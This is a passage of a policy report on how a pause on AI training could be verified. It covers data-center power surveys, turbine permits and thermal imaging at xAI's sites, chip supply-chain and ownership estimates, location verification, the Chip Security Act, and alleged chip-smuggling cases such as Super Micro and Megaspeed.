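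EIA proposed the national survey on November 27, 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover data centers of 1 MW or more, with about 1,400 respondents, and that the public can comment until January 26, 2027. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, gives 2027 as the planned start. It also describes a new rule from the federal energy regulator that applies in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States. Utilities there must report customers that use 50 MW or more to a registry of large loads.

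| Record | Who can see it | Detail | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility meter readings | The utility and its customer | One site, often hourly | Almost immediate |
| Interconnection requests | Utilities and grid operators; the public sees some | One project, possibly speculative or duplicated | Often years before operation |
| Demand forecasts | Public | Region or utility | Years ahead |
| State electricity statistics | Public | Totals by state and type of customer | Months or more afterward |
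| Proposed EIA survey | EIA, which would publish results | Sites of 1 MW or more | Once a year |

An annual survey would be too slow to catch a training run of two to four months, but it could give a verifier a list of sites to compare with a country's declarations. No American agency has such a list now.

### What permits and generators imply

Diesel backup generators pollute the air, so an American data center normally needs an air-quality permit for them. Epoch AI uses these permits to find the number of generators and each one's capacity. The applications often also include blueprints, the planned number of buildings and the owner's name.

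Operators often install enough backup generators to carry a site's full peak load, and then the generators' combined capacity is a fair estimate of total facility power. But Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than the peak, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. Spare generators can make the estimate too high. Backup generators also stay off while the grid is working, so a permit for them is not evidence that the site is running.

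Permits also describe plans, which can change. Microsoft, for example, paused construction of the second phase of its Wisconsin data center in January 2025. Equipment on site without a permit matters more for verification, and xAI provided an unusually well-documented example.

### The turbines at xAI's Memphis site

xAI didn't wait for the grid. It brought in gas turbines on trailers to power Colossus, and in August 2024 the county health department said that it had issued no permits for them because they were temporary. The department's director later said that her office had learned of the turbines when the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, asked for a copy of the permit. For the next year, different kinds of evidence gave different numbers.

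| Date | Evidence | Turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Statements by utility and chamber of commerce officials | 18 |
| January 2025 | xAI's permit application | 15, of 16 MW each |
| End of March 2025 | Aerial photographs | 35 on site |
| Spring 2025 | Statement by the mayor of Memphis | 15 running, the rest for backup |
| Late April 2025 | Thermal images from an aircraft | 33 giving off significant heat |
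| July 1, 2025 | Satellite image | At least 24 on site |
| July 2, 2025 | County permit | 15 allowed |
| October 19, 2025 | Satellite image | 12 visible |

The first five rows come from Wittenberg's account. The July figures are from the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025), and the October count is from the Federation of American Scientists.

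The permit application may have been accurate, since it covered only the turbines that xAI meant to keep permanently, eight of which had not yet arrived. The other 28 turbines on site were temporary, and xAI's consultant argued that temporary sources need no permit for up to 364 days. The law center replied that no such exemption exists for turbines, while xAI told Fortune (2025) that the units complied with all applicable laws. Either way, anyone who used the application to count the turbines on site would have missed more than half of them.

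The aerial photographs showed how many turbines there were, but not which were running, because an idle turbine looks like a running one. The thermal images did show which were running, and they contradicted the mayor's statement. This is probably the clearest public case of thermal images contradicting an official statement about whether equipment was running.

The thermal images didn't show how much power the turbines were producing. All 35 had a combined capacity of 422 MW, according to DatacenterDynamics. (Wittenberg gives nearly the same figure for the 15 turbines in the application, which must be a mistake, since 15 units of 16 MW total 240 MW.) The site needed about 300 MW and was getting 150 MW from the grid, so the turbines were probably supplying about 150 MW, little more than a third of their capacity, even though nearly all of them were hot. An analyst who assumed that hot turbines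 were running at full output would have overestimated their power nearly threefold.

xAI did much the same for its next data center, Colossus 2. This time it parked 27 turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, with a capacity of nearly 500 MW according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*. In January 2026 the news organization Floodlight flew a thermal drone over them and found 15 running without permits. Public records showed that 18 had been in use since November, as reported in Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, so a single flight can miss machines that happen to be off that day. State regulators maintained that trailer-mounted turbines were exempt, despite a federal ruling to the contrary two weeks earlier. The number on site later reached 57, according to the Memphis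 Flyer. The legal question is still open. A federal court refused in November to dismiss a lawsuit over the turbines, as Ireland reported in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (2026).

### Sites that make their own power

A data center that generates all of its own electricity may not appear in a utility's meter readings or a grid operator's forecasts. If it generates half, as Colossus did, these sources show only half of its electricity use. EIA asks about on-site generation in its pilot surveys partly to fill this gap.

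A site that generates its own power instead of using the grid creates other evidence. A simple gas turbine turns roughly a third of its fuel's energy into electricity and releases most of the rest as hot exhaust. A site that makes 100 MW this way therefore releases around 300 MW of total heat, three times as much as it would on grid power. The turbines also need gas, and a gas supplier's meter is about as informative as an electricity meter. xAI built a gas main to feed its turbines in Memphis, according to the Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024).

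Exhaust is also regulated, at least in principle. The Southern Environmental Law Center estimated from manufacturers' specifications, not site measurements, that the Memphis turbines emitted 1,200 to 2,000 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. The permit system failed in Memphis because it depended on the owner applying and on the county asking questions. A records request and two flights provided the evidence that exposed this failure.

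### Access in the United States and China

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, where many local governments post permits online, utilities sometimes answer questions publicly and a private group can hire a plane. Epoch AI notes that access to permits varies across the country and even more across the world. It had to rely mainly on satellite images and local government announcements for Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia.

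The Chinese state owns the country's main grid companies, so a foreign verifier who wanted electricity data would have to request it from the government under inspection. Beijing could use the same meters to police its own companies very effectively, but other countries would have to trust the result or negotiate access to the data. China can already read American permits and newspapers without any agreement. Thermal satellites reduce this imbalance because they need no permission, but the thermal images that worked best in Memphis and Southaven came from an aircraft and a drone.

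### What else draws a steady load

A verifier with every meter reading in a country would still have to work out which ones came from AI data centers. A cluster of 10,000 H100e draws about 10 MW day and night. Most offices and shops don't draw power that steadily, but Koopmanschap and Barten list many sites that do, including smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, and large hospital and university campuses. A verifier could rule out most of these with a satellite image or a visit, since a smelter or a hospital doesn't look much like a data center.

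Cryptocurrency mines are much harder to rule out. Like AI data centers, they are buildings full of chips that run day and night and need a lot of cooling. In 2024 EIA identified 137 of them in the United States, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The average site had 75 MW, enough for 60,000 or more H100s, and the largest had up to 500 MW. Neither counting cooling units nor using a better thermal camera would distinguish a mine from an AI data center. SatVu's thermal image of the Rockdale mine would look much the same if the chips there were training a language model.

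## Counting chips from factory to owner

Unlike AI chips, bitcoin-mining chips do only one kind of calculation and cannot train a language model. A verifier who knew where every AI chip had gone could tell which warm buildings might be used for AI training. Nobody has such a record. Researchers have good estimates of how many AI chips exist and rougher ones of who owns them, but know much less about where each chip is.

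### From design to data center

Companies like Nvidia design AI chips but don't make them. Nvidia sends its designs to TSMC, which prints the circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. Other companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC joins the processor and memory into a single unit, which people usually call an AI chip. An assembler builds these units into servers, which may then pass through several traders.

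The table lists the main firms at each step and the records that a business in that position would ordinarily keep.

| Step | Firms | Record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Six large designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon | Orders for wafers and packaging | Designer and manufacturer |
| Fabrication | TSMC for nearly all advanced chips made outside China | Wafers finished for each customer | TSMC |
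| HBM | Mainly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Memory shipped to each customer | Memory makers |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | Finished chips of each model | TSMC and the designer |
| Server assembly | Several, including Dell and Supermicro | Invoices, serial numbers and export papers | Assembler and customs offices |
| Resale | Many distributors, resellers and cloud companies | Invoices and export papers | Each trader, and customs if the goods cross a border |
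| Installation | Many owners, a few of them very large | List of equipment | Owner or operator |

Chips are easiest to count in the early steps because few firms are involved. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of the supply of advanced wafers, packaging and HBM the leading designers use. A large secret batch of chips would need all three, so TSMC would have to hide the wafers and packaging, and a memory maker would have to hide the HBM. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* assigns components to the quarter when manufacturers used them, which can be earlier than the quarter when the finished chips were sold. Even so, the public estimates released in May 2026 stopped at the end of 2025, while an inspector with access to TSMC's own records could count chips as they left the factory.

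After the first sale, no single firm has to know where a chip is. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher interviewed in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), explained that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller on its way to the user. Each knows its own supplier and customer. Nvidia assembles only a minority of the servers that contain its chips, so its first customer is often not the one that will use them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that designers record revenue when they deliver to this first customer, which adds to the usual delay between delivery and use.

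### From revenue to chip counts

TSMC and the designers don't publish their production records, so outsiders have to work backward from money. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the revenue from "compute" that the company reports every quarter. This excludes most networking equipment, and Epoch AI subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services. It then divides the revenue among chip models, mainly using what executives tell investors, and divides each model's share by an average price:

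Chips shipped = compute revenue × the model's share ÷ average price

In spring 2025, for example, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, a slower chip it designed for China. That was about 13% of its compute revenue of roughly $35 billion. Epoch AI puts the H20's price that year at $10,000 to $13,000, so Nvidia shipped between 350,000 and 460,000. The range is due entirely to uncertainty about the price, which Nvidia doesn't publish. Reported H100 prices range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because only some include a share of the server cost.

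Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check on the method in late 2025, when he disclosed how many chips the company had shipped through October 2025, excluding China. His figures covered the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the newer Blackwell generation.

| Generation | Epoch AI's estimate | Nvidia's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
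| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | 2% too low |

The total is closer than either part, as we would expect if Epoch AI had assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. Other explanations would also fit, such as Epoch AI overestimating Blackwell prices. The Hopper comparison is not a fully independent test, because Epoch AI raised its price estimates for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's figures. Still, it is impressive that an outsider using only public documents came within 15% of the truth for both generations. But the estimate missed 460,000 Blackwells, each faster than two H100s, which could fill at least four sites like the hypothetical one with 200,000 H100e.

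Huang actually gave the Blackwell figure as six million GPUs, because each package contains two pieces of processor silicon, which he counted separately. An agreement that limited the number of chips would have to define what counts as one chip.

The method works less well for chips that companies design for themselves. Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, which orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's comments to investors, and the price of a TPU from the cost of its parts plus Broadcom's likely profit margin. Epoch AI is least sure of its estimate for Amazon's Trainium chips, which relies on indirect evidence and only a few analysts, though large Trainium data centers provide a minimum.

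### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI also assigns the chips it has counted to owners, using company disclosures, capital spending and analysts' estimates. In spring 2026 its count by owner covered the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s, of which it assigned 15.7 million to named companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese companies as a group and the rest to other buyers around the world.

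Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity. Google alone has about 25%, the equivalent of 5 million Nvidia H100s, mostly in its own TPU chips. Chinese companies had just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips.

These figures are already old. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing capacity sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year, or doubling every nine months. If the total grew at the same rate, it reached about 40 million H100e around the end of September. About 9 million of that would have no named owner if the unattributed share stayed the same.

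The figure of 15.7 million H100e comes from a statistical model of each company's share of sales, not from tracing individual chips to their owners. A verifier therefore can't use it to identify which chips Microsoft has. The ledger also doesn't cover where chips are located, and American cloud companies often build abroad. Even ownership can be hard to assign. Outside investors will own part of Meta's planned Hyperion data center, for example, but Epoch AI credits such sites to the technology company.

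Verifying a pause also requires distinguishing the owner of the chips from the operator who runs the site and the user whose program runs on the chips. Amazon owns and operates the chips at New Carlisle, and Anthropic uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important developers, rent nearly all of their computing capacity, so they hardly appear in a list of owners. Any breach of a limit on training would be the user's, but the owner or operator has the customer records and can shut the chips off. The ledger is therefore still useful for working out whom to ask.

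The US government has recently begun to regulate users as well as buyers. On November 19, 2026, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that enforces American export controls, took effect. BIS (2026) said the rule aims to stop customers from getting around export restrictions by renting chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. One H100 counts as 15,832 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The threshold applies to linked data centers together, so an operator can't avoid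 it by splitting a customer's work among several buildings.

The rule applies to what an exporter knows, though, and a landlord may not know much about a tenant's parent company. The rule also makes it harder for manufacturers and packaging firms to treat an unapproved designer's advanced chips as exempt. This moves more of the checking to manufacturing and packaging, where there are few firms to watch.

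### What customs records can show

Customs offices record what crosses a border, its value and often its quantity, under product codes that most countries share. None of these codes is specific to AI chips. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses code 854231, which covers processors and controllers, as a stand-in for AI chips, and code 847180 for servers. World imports under 854231 came to $304 billion in 2023, but the code also covers processors for laptops and washing machines. World Trade Atlas points out that codes like these cannot separate AI chips from ordinary ones.

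Chips also cross borders inside other products. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that the United States would need to import about 15% of the world's chips to cover its use. Recorded imports are only 3%, or $40 billion in 2023, presumably because most chips arrive inside servers, phones and cars. Anyone who looked only at imports under the trade code for processors would greatly underestimate how much AI hardware the country has.

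Prices help distinguish AI servers from others. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) found in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* that servers in trade data for Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each. A server with eight H100s costs about $280,000, and most ordinary servers cost far less, so many of the servers in the data must contain AI chips. An average can't show how many do, or which model of chip they contain. SemiAnalysis calls the public figures infallible, which is too strong.

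Comparing one country's import records with another's export records can reveal unrecorded trade. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. But such records also differ for innocent reasons. SemiAnalysis found that China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports exporting to China, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was first shipped. A Taiwanese server resold to China through Malaysia therefore appears only in China's figure, whether or not the resale was legal.

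In October 2026 Epoch AI released its AI Chip Imports explorer, which uses customs records and estimates of domestic production to work out where chips end up. The method depends on nearly all advanced AI chips being packaged in Taiwan, so that most of them first appear in Taiwan's export records. Epoch AI found that 72% of the AI computing capacity acquired since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China made itself. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

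China's share is 18% by number of chips but 10% by computing capacity, because it relies more on slower models. The 10% figure is nearly double China's share in the ownership ledger, but the explorer covers a later period and counts chips by country, while the ledger counts them by the owner's nationality and leaves out smuggled ones. Neither can replace a list of sites, since customs records usually don't trace chips past the port and a country's total doesn't show how many are in any one building.

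### Registering and locating chips

Several research groups want a registry of individual chips to track them after the first sale. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) proposed that sellers notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's research center CSET, proposes making a single body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, however often the chip changes hands. Without such a body, nobody could tell whether a chip found in Jakarta, for example, was supposed to be there. The body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

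It is easiest to start a registry with new chips. If the world's AI chip capacity keeps doubling every nine months, a registry that recorded every new chip from today would cover half of that capacity in nine months. But if a pause also stopped chip production, almost all the chips left to register would already be in data centers, and the registry would depend on owners' declarations and inspectors' visits.

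A registry also needs a way to check that its entries are still accurate. The leading proposal is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a message and the chip replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 3,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers and can't be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion also causes delays. GPS would be more precise, but its signals are too weak to get through a data center's walls and are easy to fake.

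*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, concluded that companies could soon add signal timing to chips through software alone, and fairly cheaply. CSET compared signal timing with GPS, physical inspections, video inspections, inventory software and other methods, and found only signal timing and physical inspections secure enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, signal timing always found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. CSET still recommends inspections to follow up leads, and warns that the shortcomings of location verification have received too little attention. One limit is that a chip with no network connection can't respond, so the verifier knows it is missing but not whether it is broken, in storage or running somewhere else.

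For a pause, these systems would be most useful for showing that declared chips had stayed at their declared sites. They wouldn't show what the chips were doing, because a chip at its declared site responds just as quickly during a forbidden training run.

Nvidia already has part of the technology for tracking chips. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored a bill to require it, recalled Nvidia staff saying in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry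 Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not comment.

Nvidia has since moved closer to Foster's position. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reported on December 2 that Nvidia would make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers. The next day, senators from both parties questioned Huang about smuggled chips (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). A tracking system run by Nvidia could help the US government, but other countries would have little reason to trust it. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

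### The Chip Security Act

The bill Foster cosponsored, the Chip Security Act, was introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* (wtfvote.us). Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on Senator Banks' website, reported that the Senate version was expected to include it. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Negotiators were still working on the chip provisions in mid-November, with a final text due in December.

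The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department would choose the mechanism, which could be signal timing or periodic inspections. If the bill became law this month, the requirement might not apply until December 2027. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the long deadline and to the word "periodic", since an owner who can predict an inspection can prepare for it. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but arms-control inspectors rely on short notice for the same reason. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a license to operate, which a system would check before the chips could connect.

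A bigger limitation for a pause is that the act covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. Its purpose is to keep the chips out of China. The system would mostly exclude the 72% of computing capacity that has gone to the United States, which other governments would want to see first.

### Chips made in China

Nearly every count described so far depends on TSMC, on American companies' accounts or on a border crossing. A chip that a Chinese company designs, a Chinese factory makes and a Chinese data center installs may involve none of these. Such chips are no longer a small exception, since by April 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing capacity in China, at least by the speeds on data sheets.

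Outsiders know more about some Chinese designers than others. Cambricon is publicly traded, and its 2025 annual report gives how many units it made and sold across all its products, so Epoch AI can apply much the same revenue method as for Nvidia. Huawei is not publicly traded, and Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates of its output. The 10% share in the imports explorer therefore combines customs records, which can be checked against another country's records, with production estimates that mostly can't be checked that way. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats a separate count of China's known AI computing systems as a minimum because little information about them is public.

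The Chinese government could presumably get production records from its own factories, much as Taiwan's could from TSMC. Foreign verifiers would need Beijing to share those records, and would probably need inspectors in the factories to confirm them. Without that access, they would have to look for the finished data centers, as Epoch AI did at Horinger, and would have no shipping records to check their chip estimates against.

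## What chip smuggling cases show about tracking

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have been taking them there anyway. They have to get past most of the supply chain's records, such as invoices and export papers, and sometimes a visit from the seller. Their cases are the best test so far of chip tracking against people trying to defeat it, but they are a biased sample because the public mostly hears about smugglers who get caught.

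### How many chips reached China

The most detailed public estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It starts with twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and press investigations. The smallest involves a college student with six chips. The twelve cases cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, but the two largest, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of that computing capacity. If investigators and reporters had missed those two, the public record would show only about 30,000 H100e.

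Epoch AI then estimates the true total with two separate models. The diversion model starts with the alleged cases, discounts them for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and scales up the rest to account for undetected smuggling. The resale model is based on the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. It multiplies the number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for companies that arrange their own imports.

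| Model | Median, H100e | 90% interval, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, smuggling would have supplied most of China's capacity.

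The combined interval is the narrowest because Epoch AI averages random draws from the two models, and a low draw from one often offsets a high draw from the other. This is reasonable only if the models' errors are independent. Both models rely on press reports, and some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

### Why the range is so wide

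The diversion model depends mostly on its assumption about what share of smuggling has come to light. Nobody has measured this detection rate, but Epoch AI estimates that it is between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%. It based the estimate partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it cites detection rates of 25% and 33%. It argues that the rate is higher than for some other illegal trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also trace that person's earlier shipments.

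The total depends on how many of the chips reached China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers did, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. If we take the midpoints and deduct another fifth for inaccurate reporting, roughly 150,000 H100e remain across all twelve cases.

| Assumed detection rate | Implied total, H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
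| 25% | 600,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

These totals cover nearly the whole range of the diversion model. Learning exactly what happened to the Super Micro and Megaspeed chips would narrow it much less than learning the detection rate. (One of the report's footnotes puts the upper end of the rate at 60%, which would raise the lowest total to 250,000.)

Two earlier estimates were somewhat lower. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024. A ChinaTalk analyst used that figure as the starting point for an estimate for 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts China's chips in H100e, as Epoch AI does. The table gives Epoch AI's reported medians. The medians for separate years don't add up exactly to the median of the total.

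| Period | Earlier estimate, chips | Epoch AI, chips | Earlier estimate, H100e | Epoch AI, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (CNAS) | 136,000 | 169,000 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 (ChinaTalk) | 216,000 | 280,000 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | 378,000 | 466,000 | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's total is 23% higher in chips but 47% higher in computing capacity, because it assumes that smugglers moved more of the newest chips. Each median is well inside the other estimates' intervals, but this agreement is weak confirmation because the three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's number, and Epoch AI took most of its assumptions about Chinese vendors from CNAS.

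### The Super Micro servers

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to divert servers from an American manufacturer, widely reported to be Super Micro Computer. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of the servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. The defendants allegedly had many of them sent on to China. Prosecutors give a firm value only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when they say at least $510 million of servers were sent there.

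These are still mostly allegations. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Willy Sun, a broker, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls. His plea does not establish how much equipment reached China. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The third defendant is still at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

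Super Micro, the seller, inspected the buyer's premises in August 2025, and its compliance team recorded 2,107 servers there. Prosecutors allege that the team saw non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. The defendants allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Security cameras recorded those preparations, and prosecutors have the footage.

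The weakness in these inspections was already public. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cited a December 2024 investigation by The Information, a technology news site, which found that smugglers with advance notice had fooled inspectors in much the same way. In another case on Epoch AI's list, Nvidia carried out an on-site inspection because of the size of a $120 million order, but Epoch AI still counts the 2,400 chips as diverted.

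Checking electricity use would have been better than counting servers. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, which would need more than 100 MW of IT power to run. According to the indictment, the buyer didn't have the capacity to store or use that many servers. An inspector who asked for the power bills, or switched on a random sample of servers, would have had a good chance of noticing that something was wrong. The buyer could have claimed that the servers were waiting for installation, but that excuse becomes less plausible every month because the hardware loses value quickly.

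The alleged scheme began around October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), so about 29 months passed before the charges. The government knew before the public did. Epoch AI notes that Commerce had put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before prosecutors unsealed the indictment. The published allegations don't explain what first raised suspicion.

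### The chips missing at Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company with data centers in Malaysia. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip used for AI, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to press reporting quoted by Epoch AI. When Nvidia cataloged the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI values the 50,000 missing GPUs at about $1.7 billion. It counts them as 111,000 H100e, more than half the capacity of the hypothetical 200,000-H100e site.

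Chip tracking is most useful when import records can be compared with site counts, as they can here, but both are rarely available. Neither number looks odd alone, and only the comparison reveals the gap. It doesn't show where the missing chips are, though. Some could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit, so Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

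Other warning signs appeared much earlier. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, describes a company with no customers, no experience running data centers and $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. The company then raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Its lenders and Nvidia were in a position to ask why, and its ownership and financial records would also have helped a verifier.

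The official timeline comes mainly from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments (Department of Justice, 2026). The first event comes from McGuire. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports the Singaporean investigation, and *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) reports the last event.

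| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Megaspeed becomes a certified Nvidia cloud provider, four days after a change of owner |
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation |
| February 2025 | Singapore opens its own, into possible false declarations about server purchases |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; American and Singaporean officials inspect the company and interview its chief executive |
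| November 2026 | Commerce adds Megaspeed to the Entity List, which bars it from receiving American technology without a license |

McGuire writes that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia blacklisted it, since a seller's blacklist binds only the seller. The government's restriction came 17 months after the inspection, possibly in part because Commerce paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request (EconoTimes, *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request*, 2026).

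Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the rule's reason for the listing, a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other companies are or might become involved in diversion. The listing is not a finding that they diverted anything. As of November 11, there had been no reports of charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia.

Nvidia's count established that the 86,000 GPUs it found were in the right buildings, but not who was using them or what for, which would also matter in a pause. Megaspeed's main customer was the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and American rules at the time generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad.

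### Smaller cases

Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people on August 24, 2026. They allege that 74 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, a recent Blackwell chip, reached China, according to EconoTimes. If each server holds the usual eight chips, that is about 600 chips, which would need only one or two megawatts. No satellite method described so far could reliably pick out a site that small. The case also suggests that chips counted at the factory can still disappear soon afterward.

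Ordinary business records can show signs that a small buyer is suspicious. In a Florida case, prosecutors say the buyer was a real estate company that had never completed a real estate deal. Epoch AI attributes 400 chips to it. A bank or supplier could have noticed that mismatch without knowing anything about AI.

Export papers were a weak check in some cases because the shipments looked legal. Prosecutors in Los Angeles described shipments labeled for Malaysia or Singapore, when exports to those countries didn't require a license, and the paperwork appeared valid when the goods left the United States. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged attempt to send chips worth millions of dollars through Thailand. Epoch AI leaves known failed attempts out of its total, but they still help show which routes smugglers favor.

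The Justice Department says it has charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. That is a lot of enforcement by past standards, but it doesn't help much in estimating the detection rate, because a rise in charges could mean more smuggling, better policing or both.

### The gap in Malaysia's trade records

Customs data can reveal diversion even when no one has identified a smuggler. Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade in 2024 and 2025 differ by $3.2 billion, a gap that Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

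Smuggled servers can appear in Chinese records because American export controls are not Chinese law, so an importer has little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. The exporter, however, has a strong reason to hide the destination from Malaysia and the United States. We would therefore expect smuggling to produce a gap in this direction.

Legal resale through a third country can produce the same gap, and an investigator can't distinguish it from smuggling using the totals alone. They would need individual shipment records from both sides.

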